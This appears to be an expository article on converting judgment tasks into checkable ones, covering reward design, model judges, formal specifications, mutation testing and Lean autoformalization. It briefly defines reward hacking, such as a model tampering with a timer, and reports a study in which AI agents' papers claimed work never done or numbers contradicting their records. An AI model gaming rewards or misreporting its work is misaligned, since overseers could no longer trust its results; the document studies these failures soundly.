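# Making judgment tasks checkable through formalization, instrumentation and decomposition

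## What it means to make a task checkable

Making a task checkable means replacing someone's opinion of finished work with a test that a program can run, or that different people can apply with much the same result. Some tasks come with such a test; anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, however long it took to solve. Most professional work has no such test, so a manager reads a report, or a teacher reads an essay, and forms a view. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) want tests for such work too, because they train and evaluate their systems on very large numbers of verdicts. Their methods include writing formal specifications, automatically translating ordinary language into formal language, recording outcomes in instrumented environments, running results through simulators, scoring work against lists of criteria, and splitting a text or task into parts small enough to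 check one at a time.

### Target, surrogate, loss and drift

The *target* is what the people who set a task want from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *surrogate* is a checkable condition or score that they use in its place, and *conversion* means replacing a judgment about the target with a check of the surrogate. For example, a hospital makes a conversion if it wants safe and bearable working patterns (the target) and accepts any schedule in which nobody works more than five days in a row (the surrogate).

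*Conversion loss* is the part of the target that the surrogate does not measure, even when nobody is trying to score well on it. Five days in a row may include two evening shifts that each end shortly before a morning shift, which the rule misses from the day the hospital adopts it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) similarly describes written instructions to an AI system as a "lossy projection" of what the user has in mind. That includes the options the user has already rejected and the reasons why, little of which gets written down.

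*Drift* is a growing gap between surrogate and target. It happens when somebody optimizes the surrogate, or when circumstances change while the check stays the same.

Let T(y) be how well an output y serves the target and S(y) its score on the surrogate, both from 0 to 1. A surrogate has loss when two outputs have the same S but different T, and a careful person can find such pairs before the check goes into use. Drift is a rise in the monthly average of S − T over time, which no single inspection can reveal. A surrogate with heavy loss may go for years without drifting if nobody optimizes for the score and the setting stays the same.

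### Rewards, model judges and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times. Here the system is usually a language model, a program that produces text. Each attempt earns a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that higher-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the right method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, summarizes the idea as checking the model's final result and ignoring how it got there.

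Researchers call a reward verifiable when a program can compute it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training a model with such rewards. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. On math problems, a program compared the final answer with the known result, and on programming problems, it ran the model's code against prepared test cases. The training procedure then computed an "advantage" for each answer by subtracting the average reward of the 16 from that answer's reward and dividing by their standard deviation. This measured how well each answer did relative to the other attempts at the same question, so a question on which all 16 earned the same reward provided no advantage signal. Accuracy on a 2024 math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

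When no program can decide whether an output meets a criterion, developers often use a model judge, a language model that makes the decision. Model judges are quick, but their marks need calibration. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared marks from seven model judges with those that teaching assistants had given to student projects. Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, 0.74, but were on average 41 points lower out of 100. A teacher could use such marks to rank the projects, but not to decide which ones pass. The judges used a slightly modified rubric and had no report on whether the students' code ran, which may explain some of the difference.

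*Reward hacking* is scoring well on the reward by means that do not serve the target. For example, a model asked to make a program faster might tamper with the timer. Papers define the term differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves it for exploits aimed at the reward or the measuring mechanism, and uses "specification gaming" for the broader habit of meeting the letter of an objective without its purpose. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also counts neglect of whatever is not measured, even when no trick is involved.

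DeepSeek kept learned reward models (neural networks trained to predict a preference or a grade) out of its reasoning training because it had found them susceptible to hacking at scale. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and describes the only remaining failure as an answer that passes the check without being correct. This failure matters little for math problems with known results, but it can be most of the difficulty in a judgment task converted into a checkable one, because an answer can pass the check and still be wrong about whatever the conversion left out.

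### Why developers want conversions

The first reason is volume. DeepSeek's run took 10,400 training steps with 512 answers each, and each answer needed a verdict, for a total of about 5.3 million. In the expert grading for *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, one comparison of finished documents took over an hour. At an hour each, 5.3 million verdicts would take more than 2,600 people a year of full-time work.

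Consistency between judges matters as well. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). By contrast, human raters in *MKA* (2026), another test on professional tasks, were almost unanimous, and a model judge differed from their majority verdict on only 3.8% of criteria. Agreement was higher in MKA because its criteria are factual: a computed value within a tolerance, a required field, a formatting rule.

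Some of that agreement comes from asking a narrower question. GDPval's experts judged which of two documents was better, while MKA's raters checked whether particular things were present and correct. People can agree perfectly that a document contains every required field even when the document is useless. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, likewise notes that rewards from programs are often less noisy than human preferences but usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

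*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* predicts from these considerations that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. It lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check correlates closely with quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. It adds that preparation can change how checkable a task is. An answer key makes a math problem trivial to grade, and good tests make code quick to grade. Conversion extends this kind of preparation to tasks that have no answer key.

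*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and notes that most evaluations of AI's ability to automate AI research use verifiable tasks. Scientific research includes both kinds of task. In *REE*, Xuan (2026) gave agents (models that act over many steps) 100 research problems, each with a numerical score and an expert solution. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to scientific papers, and the scientists who proposed the directions set conditions that each follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 submissions met them all. In 114 cases the paper failed an integrity check, most often because it reported work the agent had never done or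 numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed the engineering unaided, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

These studies do not measure the size of the gap, because they used different agents and different standards for success, and meeting every condition in a list is stricter than beating one number. The two-paper study also used older models than those in REE, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Agents can also fail at tasks with measurable outcomes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one, and the best attempt reached 15% of the human gain, which was fully measurable. Still, the gap is large enough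 to matter when reading benchmark scores. An evaluator who tests only what a program can grade will learn little about other tasks, and in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that such scores can understate ability as well as overstate it.

### One schedule, four conversions

A head nurse draws up next month's shifts for a ward of 30 and writes a memo to explain them. The goal is for patients to get proper care, for the nurses to find their hours bearable and fair, and for everyone to understand the plan. At present, the head nurse looks at the draft and decides whether it is good enough.

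*The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that expresses scheduling requirements as formal constraints at a Japanese hospital with about 760 nurses. Hard constraints set limits that every schedule must respect, such as a maximum of five or six consecutive workdays and a minimum number of nurses for each group, shift and day. Soft constraints can be violated, but each violation adds a penalty. For staffing levels, the penalty is the square of the shortfall, so one shift that is two nurses short adds four points, while two shifts that are each one nurse short add two points in total. A program then searches for a schedule that meets every hard constraint and minimizes the penalties in order of priority.

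The constraints miss knowledge that the head nurse has never put into words. Much of it came out only when a head nurse saw a generated schedule and pointed out something unacceptable. The team repeated a cycle of generating, reviewing and revising every four weeks for about a year, and still calls its formulation "inherently incomplete". Such rules are better at rejecting schedules than at approving them. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls such checks one-sided, meaning that they can reliably expose some bad solutions but cannot certify a good one.

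A **simulator of patient demand** generates many possible months of admissions and counts the hours in which the ward has too few nurses or too many. *A Nurse Staffing and Scheduling Problem with Bounded Flexibility and Demand Uncertainty* (2025) builds the same two quantities, under-supply and over-supply, into a scheduling model. A simulator that models only patients counts every scheduled nurse as present, so it scores a punishing schedule as highly as a gentle one with the same cover. In practice, some nurses stay at home because of the schedule. Holton, Rasmussen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design*, surveyed 688 nurses and midwives in Australia. Of those who answered the question, 59.1% had taken personal leave in the previous six months because their roster had tired them out, and 54.7% because it had not met their requests.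 These figures are self-reported and don't show how many shifts were lost.

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a piece of work. A rubric for a nurse schedule might include whether any nurse can find their own shifts within a minute and whether night shifts fall evenly on junior and senior staff. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures fairness by dividing novices' share of night shifts by their share of the nursing staff. At a hospital in Taiwan, novices made up 26.9% of the nurses and worked 42.1% of the night shifts, a ratio of 1.56. After the hospital introduced a scheduling program, the ratio was 1.02. The study compared two halves of one year without a control group, so other changes may have helped.

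A rubric applied to the published schedule doesn't cover what managers do afterwards, such as redeployment, which means sending a nurse to work in another area, often at the start of a shift. When Holton and colleagues asked how fairly wards handled redeployment, the average rating was 34.6 out of 100, and respondents thought the same people usually had to move.

A claim-by-claim check splits the memo into single statements, such as "nobody works more than five days in a row" or "we granted every request for leave", and compares each with the schedule. This check misses omissions. If the Yamanashi program can't find a schedule that satisfies all the hard constraints, users can let it break some of them. A memo about such a month could contain only true statements and still not mention that the night of the 14th is one nurse short.

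### Stating the goal, observing the result, dividing the judgment

People tend to use "verifiable" without distinguishing three operations that the schedule example separates: stating the goal exactly, making the result observable, and dividing the judgment into parts. Each can fail independently, and fixing one does not fix another.

The constraints state part of the goal exactly, but checking them still requires evidence. For example, nobody can check the constraint "No patient waits more than ten minutes after pressing the call button" on a ward that keeps no record of calls. That ward needs a call log rather than more criteria in the rubric.

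A log or simulator makes results observable but doesn't determine which results matter. *UI-Mate* (2026), which concerns agents that operate ordinary software through the screen, illustrates the difference. Each training task has a starting state, a finished reference state, and a program that reads the state and returns 0 or 1. The program must return 0 for the starting state and 1 for the reference state, but this proves only that it can tell those two states apart. If the instruction was to save a schedule with the night shifts filled in, a program that only checked whether the file existed could meet this requirement and still accept an empty file. The developers therefore added a separate stage to test whether each program checks that the instruction was carried out.

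The rubric and the memo check divide the judgment into parts, but a part can be as much a matter of opinion as the whole. "The schedule is fair to parents of young children" is a narrower claim than "the schedule is good", but two head nurses may still disagree about it. Dividing a judgment does allow finer scores. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) rewards a model with the fraction of checklist items that a model judge marks as satisfied, so two answers that would both fail a strict test can earn different rewards. This introduces two new sources of error, because the judge may be wrong about an item and partial credit can reward incomplete work. For example, a schedule that leaves one night without a senior nurse could score 0.9 on a ten-item checklist.

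## Formal specifications and what makes one right

A formal specification is a statement, in a language with exact meaning, of what a system must do. A program's specification usually has up to three parts. A *precondition* is what must be true before the program starts, such as "the list has at least one item". A *postcondition* is what must be true of the result. An *invariant* is a condition that stays true while the program runs. Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs, has a keyword for each (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, *MutDafny*, 2025), and its software tries to prove that the code meets them.

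For a program f, the precondition and postcondition combine into one claim:

For every input x, if Pre(x) is true, then Post(x, f(x)) is true.

Running the program tests this claim on a few inputs, while a proof covers every input. Invariants often make the proof possible. Suppose a program sorts a list by taking one item at a time and inserting it in the right place among the items it has already handled. The invariant is that after k steps, the first k items are in order. This is true after one step, because a single item can't be out of order. If it is true after k steps, inserting the next item in the right place makes it true after k + 1. So after the last step the whole list is in order, whatever its length.

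### Verification and validation

*Verification* means showing that a system meets its specification, while *validation* means finding out whether the specification describes what people wanted. Proof software does only verification. The proof assistant Lean, for example, has a small core program, the kernel, that only checks proofs, however elaborate the software that produced them. According to its manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not whether it is the intended statement.

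*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example of an ambiguous request. Someone asks for a program to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. They may want one copy of each number, [1, 2, 3, 4], or only the numbers that never repeat, [1, 3, 4]. Each reading has an exact specification, and a proof that a program meets either one would be equally sound, so only the person who asked can choose between them.

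People therefore judge a formal specification once, before a program applies it, rather than judging every result themselves. This saves a great deal of work if they judge well, but a mistake in the specification affects every result.

### What it takes to specify sorting

The obvious postcondition for sorting, that the output is in ascending order, is too weak. A program that always returns [1, 2, 3] meets it, and so does one that returns an empty list for every input, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order.

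The postcondition has to connect the output to the input. One way is to require that both lists have the same members. *Case Study*, a tutorial for F*, another verification language, uses this condition and calls it "intentionally a bit weak" when items repeat. A program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] and still pass. The usual solution is to require that the output is a rearrangement of the input, with every value occurring the same number of times in both. For whole numbers, requiring the output to be a sorted rearrangement leaves exactly one acceptable output for each input.

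Ties matter when the items are more than numbers. If a hospital sorts its nurses by years of service, two nurses with seven years each can appear in either order. If the list was already alphabetical and the hospital wants to keep that order among nurses with equal service, it must add the condition that tied items stay in their original order. Programmers call such sorting stable. Henglein (2008) models sorting and stable sorting separately in *What is a sorting function*.

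Henglein defines both purely by their inputs and outputs, leaving out running time and whether the program rearranges the list in place or builds a new one. A program could therefore meet the order and rearrangement conditions by trying every possible ordering until it found a sorted one. But 20 items have about 2.4 quintillion orderings, and at a billion per second the search could take 77 years. To exclude such a program, the specification needs a limit on the number of steps, and perhaps another on memory. Authors often omit these limits because they make proofs harder. Course notes at Princeton University, for instance, work out the time and memory a typical list operation uses but don't prove the figures.

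### From the program to the world

The result of sorting is data inside a computer, but most targets concern something outside it. Zave and Jackson's *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) provides a scheme for such cases, with three kinds of statement. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page, collects the paper's definitions:

- The requirement, R, is what the customer wants to be true in the world.
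- The domain assumptions, W, describe how the world behaves regardless of the machine.
- The specification, S, describes what the machine itself must do. (In the previous section, S stood for a score.)

The developer's task is to find an S for which

W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from W and S together. Zave writes that the framework makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements engineering is complete.

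Jackson and Zave's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995) works through the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. One requirement is that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins. The software can't observe entries, but it receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the turnstile.

The assumptions connect these signals to entries. Each visitor must push the barrier before entering, and the next visitor can't push until the first has entered, so there are never more entries than pushes. Nobody can push a locked barrier. A hydraulic damper slows the barrier, so at least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more milliseconds pass before the next push.

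The specification can now mention only things that the software observes or controls. When the number of pushes equals the number of coins, the software must keep a locked turnstile locked, and must lock an unlocked one in less than 760 milliseconds. Pushes then never exceed coins. Entries never exceed pushes, so entries never exceed coins either, which is the requirement.

Suppose the damper wears out, so that a second visitor can push 400 milliseconds after the first. One visitor pays and pushes, and the software waits 700 milliseconds before locking, as the specification allows, because another coin might arrive and make locking unnecessary. In that time a second visitor pushes through without paying. The software has met its specification and the proof is correct, but the requirement has been violated. The proof showed only that the requirement holds if the assumptions do, and the assumption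 about the barrier's timing is now false. One could find the problem by timing the barrier, but not by rechecking the proof.

Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, describes a way to look for such problems in advance by supposing that each doubtful assumption is false and searching for circumstances that would make it so. One example is a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up. Its design assumes that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator, but starting the air conditioning also speeds it up, so the brake could release when the driver doesn't want to move. The designers could make an exception for air conditioning or have the driver release the brake with a button instead. The search can find only circumstances that somebody thinks of.

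The requirement can also fail to capture what the client wants. Jackson and Zave ask whether the turnstile project is about controlling a barrier, admitting visitors or making the zoo profitable. They settle this by listing the events that their descriptions may mention, which makes a proof possible. If the zoo's owners mainly want income, even a perfect match between coins and entries is only a proxy for it.

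### Weak, strict, contradictory and vacuous specifications

*Underspecification* means that a specification accepts results that the target rules out, such as the empty list in the sorting example. Accepting several results isn't always a defect. According to lecture notes from the University of Minho, a specification may link one input to many outputs, which leaves programmers free to implement it in different ways. A sorting specification that leaves the order of ties open is too weak only if somebody cares about that order.

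*Overspecification* is the opposite mistake, rejecting acceptable results. For example, someone specifying a program that finds the elements two lists have in common might require ascending order out of habit. Using that specification as a reward would train a model to avoid good answers in any other order.

A specification is *inconsistent* if no result can satisfy it. Suppose a ward needs two senior nurses every night but has only three, who can each work at most four nights a week. They can cover 12 of the 14 shifts, so no schedule exists. A scheduling program would soon expose this contradiction. Contradictory domain assumptions are more dangerous because, in ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. The developer could then prove that any machine meets the requirement, even one that does nothing. For this reason, van Lamsweerde's version of the scheme adds the condition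 that all the statements are consistent with one another.

A specification is *vacuously satisfied* when it is true for a reason unrelated to its purpose. Typically, the specification is a rule of the form "if A happens, B follows", and A never happens in the system. Engineers encounter this in model checking, in which a program examines every state a design can reach. For example, they might check that every request eventually receives a reply. If a wiring mistake prevents requests from arriving, the rule is true and the tool reports success.

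To detect this, engineers can replace "receives a reply" with something impossible and run the check again. If the new rule also passes, replies played no part in the first result, and the design never produces a request. Most detection methods rely on changes of this kind, according to Ben-David and Kupferman's *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*. Some rules are vacuous in every system, such as "after an alarm, a nurse either comes or does not come". *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* shows that these are the rules one can simplify without changing their meaning.

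A vacuous pass doesn't always mean that something is wrong, though somebody still has to find out why A never happened. For instance, a company may use one set of rules for several versions of a chip, and a rule about a feature will pass vacuously on a version that lacks it. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers in published studies did not regard every vacuous result as a problem, and that a user may wait a long time for results of no interest.

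### How people test specifications

The simplest test is to run the specification on examples. For sorting, the input [3, 1, 2] with the output [1, 2, 3] should pass. If an example fails, the specification is too strict or contradictory, or the example is wrong. Lahiri calls a specification *sound* with respect to a set of examples if it accepts all of them. This test can't show that a specification is too weak, since one with no conditions would pass. It also provides no evidence about kinds of input missing from the examples.

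Testers find weak specifications by changing the output in each example to a wrong one and counting how many of the wrong outputs the specification rejects. Lahiri uses the share rejected as a measure of *completeness*. Neither test needs a finished program, so people can use both before the code exists.

Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. GPT-4 wrote it, and expert reviewers labeled it "strong". It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and allowed no repeats. An automated test with altered outputs showed that an empty list would always pass. The corrected specification requires an element to be in the result if and only if it occurs in both lists.

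The value of this test depends on the choice of wrong answers, because almost any specification can reject nonsense. In *SpecRL* (2026), a language model proposes plausible errors, such as a result that is off by one. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and then looks for inputs on which the altered program, known as a mutant, gives a different answer. A different answer may still be acceptable if the task allows several, so Lahiri measures the share of altered outputs that a specification rejects instead of requiring it to reject them all.

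Amaral and colleagues also used mutants, but had Dafny try to prove that each one met the original specification. If it succeeds, the specification may be too weak to rule out the error. They generated 118,458 mutants from 794 programs. On average, Dafny rejected 82% of a program's mutants, excluding those that were invalid or timed out. In total, 30,459 mutants passed verification.

Surviving mutants are slow to interpret. One person took eight hours to examine 284 of them by hand, from 24 randomly chosen files. Of these, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, so no specification of results could have told them apart. Another 77 revealed weaknesses in five specifications, and the remaining 50 were inconclusive. Three of the five weak specifications accepted an empty list. Another, for adding a value to a data structure called a search tree, required the resulting tree to be valid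 but didn't require it to contain the new value, so a program that did nothing would have passed.

The 82% figure may overstate how strong the specifications are. Dafny rejects a mutant whenever it can't complete the proof, possibly because the change left it unable to show that a loop ends. Such a rejection doesn't show that the postcondition excludes a wrong result. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) notes that even when a specification does reject a mutant's wrong output, this shows only that it excludes at least one incorrect output that the testers observed.

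One can also change the specification instead of the program. IronSpec, an earlier tool that Amaral and colleagues describe, makes a specification stricter and checks whether the program still meets it. If so, the original specification required less than the program does. This check revealed two faults in a set of 14 Dafny methods. It can't determine whether people want the extra behavior or whether it is an accident of the implementation.

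Another check is to prove consequences that should follow from the specification. For example, a correct specification of sorting should imply that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. If that statement is false under the specification, the specification is missing something. One can also define the same idea twice and prove that the definitions agree. Pomona College's *Insertion sort* does this for "sorted", and says that the agreement increases confidence without proving that the specification is right. Both definitions could share an omission. For example, two equivalent definitions of "sorted" would both accept an empty list, and their agreement would not reveal that the output must also be a rearrangement of the input. Inconsistent specifications are a particular danger when proving consequences, because every expected consequence follows from them, so it helps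 to show that at least one result satisfies the specification.

Independent reviewers can find problems that none of these tests would, because they can ask whether the specification describes the right thing. But people often miss exact details. In Lahiri's evaluation, automated tests found three specifications that people had labeled wrongly and two that copying errors had made inconsistent. Amaral and colleagues found five weak specifications, four of which came from an earlier study of programs written by language models. Inspection during that study had found only one of the four.

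Reviewers also need to know what the user wants. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and shows the user a possible output to accept or reject. For "find the shared elements from two lists", the user might have to decide whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%, though the sample was small and the tasks came from benchmarks. If every candidate program makes the same wrong assumption, they won't disagree about it, and the user won't get a chance to correct it. The same limit applies when a model translates a request into several formal versions and someone compares them. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* points out that disagreement can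 reveal a plausible alternative, but only the user can confirm which one they meant.

### A fair summary

There is no agreed postcondition for "a fair summary". Suppose a hospital holds a public meeting about closing a ward, and a program has to reduce the 30-page transcript to 200 words. Parts of this are easy to formalize. A checker can count the words and confirm that every number and quotation in the summary appears in the transcript, with each quotation under the right speaker's name. If a person marks which speakers supported the closure and which opposed it, the checker can also confirm that each side gets at least 60 words.

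Some aspects of fairness are easier to formalize as a comparison between two summaries. A tester could swap the names and job titles of the hospital's director and a porter in the transcript, leave their remarks unchanged, and ask for a second summary. If an argument gets 50 words when attributed to the director and 10 when attributed to the porter, the speaker's status is affecting the program's summaries. The measurement is exact, but people might disagree about whether the difference is unfair, since a director may know more about the hospital's plans.

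A summary could pass all these checks, with every quotation and number accurate, and still mislead. For example, it might devote the opponents' 60 words to a complaint about parking and leave out a doctor's warning that the nearest alternative ward is 50 minutes away.

In Zave and Jackson's scheme, the requirement might be that someone who reads only the summary understands each side's case as well as someone who read the transcript. The program can't observe what readers understand, just as the turnstile's software can't observe entries. To prove the requirement from checks on the text, the developer would need an assumption such as "if the quotations are accurate and each side gets 60 words, readers will understand both cases". The parking example shows that this assumption is false. A longer list of checks might lead to a better assumption, but somebody would still have to test that assumption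 on readers.

Jackson and Zave faced a milder version of this problem with a zoo turnstile. They wanted anyone who had paid to be able to enter, but no turnstile can guarantee that, because other people in the queue or a police cordon might be in the way. They settled for requiring that the *machine* not prevent entry, which they made precise by having it unlock within 250 milliseconds of payment. The equivalent requirement for the summary would be that the program never misquotes anyone. This is useful and a program can check it, but opponents of the closure could still reasonably call the summary unfair.

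## Autoformalization and faithfulness to the informal meaning

Autoformalization means automatically translating ordinary language into a formal language. If it worked perfectly, nobody would have to write a formal specification by hand. Most research on it concerns mathematics, where the wording is more precise than in almost any other field. A translation is *faithful* if it means the same as the original, and faithfulness is difficult to check even in mathematics.

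### From a sentence to a proof

A language model first translates an informal statement, such as a textbook exercise, into one or more candidate statements in the language of a proof assistant, usually Lean. Lean then type-checks each candidate and rejects it if, for example, it uses an undefined name or adds a number to a set. A candidate that passes is said to *compile*. Next, a person or an automatic substitute checks whether the candidate is faithful to the informal statement. Finally, a proving program, now usually another language model, searches for a proof, and Lean's kernel checks it.

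Lean performs the type check and the proof check exactly, but neither shows that a translation is faithful. Take the sentence "For every whole number, there is a larger prime number." Both of these translations compile:

```lean
theorem first_version  : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ n < p := by sorry
theorem second_version : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, Nat.Prime p → n < p := by sorry
```

Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. The first version is faithful, and proving it takes an argument that goes back to Euclid. The second says that for every n there is a number p such that *if* p is prime, p is larger than n. The number 4 meets this condition for every n, because 4 isn't prime and so the "if" never applies. The second version is therefore vacuous and has a one-line proof.

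Other errors come from Lean's conventions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes several of these conventions. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one also gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. Translating "if a − b = 0, then a = b" using natural numbers therefore produces a false statement, since a = 2 and b = 3 is a counterexample.

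### Why no complete check exists

A program can compare two formal statements, but it can't directly compare a formal translation with the informal original, which has no exact meaning the program can use. It can compare the translation with a formal reference instead, but then somebody must have checked the reference. A language model can also judge whether the translation preserves the original meaning, but then the check relies on judgment again.

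The informal wording may also have several reasonable meanings. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) has a separate label, "not decidable", for translations that are faithful on one reasonable reading of the source and unfaithful on another.

Turning a law into a program raises the same difficulty. Suppose a statute grants employees a paid break "after six hours of work", and an employee works for four hours, stops for 20 minutes and works for three more. One programmer might add up the hours and grant the break, while another might restart the count after the pause and refuse it. Both programs would run, and both programmers could defend their reading. Comparing the programs would reveal the disagreement, but only a court or the legislature could settle it.

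Even with an agreed formal reference, no program can decide for every pair of Lean statements whether each implies the other. Logical equivalence is also too loose a standard. Once someone has proved Q, "P implies Q" is true whatever P is, so any two proved theorems are equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". The two statements about primes above are equivalent in the same way. A better proving program will accept more of these unrelated pairs as equivalent.

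### How well the partial checks work

In back-translation, a model translates the formal statement back into ordinary language, and a model compares the result with the original. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared such a judge with human Lean experts. When a translation model called Herald had 128 attempts at each problem, the judge put its accuracy at 97.5% and the experts at 62.7%. The experts looked only at the first attempt that compiled, which may explain part of the gap. With a single attempt, the judge was too strict, giving Herald 49.6% against the experts' 55.3% and another model, Kimina, 58.6% against 88.1%. Developers therefore can't correct such a judge by subtracting a fixed amount from its scores.

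In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had two models from different companies compare the informal statement directly with its Lean translation, and accepted the translation only if both gave it at least 9 out of 10. On 59 cases, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 translations it accepted. Its rejections were less reliable. Of the seven rejected translations that compiled, the reviewers considered only four unfaithful.

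The BEq measure tests whether a translation and a trusted reference imply each other, but limits the methods the proof can use. It assumes one statement and looks for a proof of the other, first by searching Lean's library and then with a language model restricted to eleven proof commands. It then repeats the process with the statements swapped. The limits should make it hard to prove either statement without using the other. BEq rarely accepts an unfaithful translation, but it misses many faithful ones. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) reports that on one set of competition problems, BEq accepted one unfaithful translation and recognized 57 of the 122 faithful ones. On a set of undergraduate problems, it recognized 8 of the 49 faithful translations.

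BEq+, a later version, replaces the model with fixed proof strategies. To test such measures, Li and colleagues assembled 100 pairs of statements in which the two statements differ in meaning, and BEq+ wrongly accepted 54 pairs as equivalent. Their own method, which accepted none, requires a proof to turn one statement into the other through permitted steps, such as reordering conditions or rewriting with an equation from Lean's library. On a standard test set, it recognized 65.6% of faithful translations, compared with 61.8% for BEq+. A translation that repeats a mistake in the reference still passes.

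*DRIFT* (2025) nevertheless relies on BEq+, citing a correlation of 0.974 with human judgments. If BEq+ misses a similar share of good translations from every system, it will still rank the systems correctly even though it misjudges many individual translations.

Developers can also generate several translations and keep the one that is equivalent to most of the others. This requires no reference, but it does require a way to recognize equivalence. Zhang and colleagues ran BEq on 183 pairs, each made up of two accepted translations of the same statement, and it certified only 113 as equivalent. A vote based on BEq would therefore split many correct translations into separate groups. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so most of the translations can contain the same misreading.

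Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, check a translation against consequences of the intended theorem. For each problem, a model drafts and experts review a set of "shadows", statements that follow from the theorem and together imply it. A translation passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply the translation. For example, if a theorem has two conclusions, each can be a shadow, and a translation that omits the second conclusion fails because it doesn't imply the second shadow. The proofs that connect the shadows to the theorem are written in advance, and most are a single command, which leaves little room to prove a shadow from scratch.

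Han and colleagues compared four checks against expert judgments, on their own long problems and on ProofNet, a benchmark of shorter undergraduate problems. In the table, precision is the share of accepted translations that the experts considered faithful, and recall is the share of faithful translations that the check accepted.

| Check | Precision, long problems | Recall, long problems | Precision, ProofNet | Recall, ProofNet |
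|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles in Lean | 17.8% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Vote of model judges | 23.5% | 9.3% | 86.5% | 88.9% |
| BEq+ | 40.0% | 18.6% | 88.7% | 65.3% |
| Shadows | 100% | 93.0% | 100% | 100% |

Only 17.8% of the long translations that compiled were faithful, so a check that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts 82.2% of the time, more often than the model judges (78.5%) or BEq+ (80.6%). The shadow check did far better, although its inventors also ran the comparison and built the references. They withdrew one topology problem because its reference was wrong. People still have to review each problem for this method, but only once, not for every translation.

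All these figures treat human judgment as the standard, but people disagree with each other. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of cases. One dispute concerned a map that had to preserve multiplication. The Lean statement didn't include this condition explicitly, because every map of the type it used preserves multiplication. Two reviewers rejected the translation and one accepted it. Correcting the human labels can also change a measure's apparent accuracy. When Li and colleagues revised the labels of their test set, the recall of BEq+ rose from 48.8% to 61.8%, although BEq+ itself hadn't changed.

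### Current accuracy

Wu, Jiang and colleagues published an early paper on the subject, *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, in 2022. The ProofNet benchmark followed in 2023, with 371 problems stated in both ordinary and formal language. It is now close to solved. Han and colleagues excluded the 31% of problems whose reference translations were known to be faulty, and found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, translated 95.3% of the rest faithfully.

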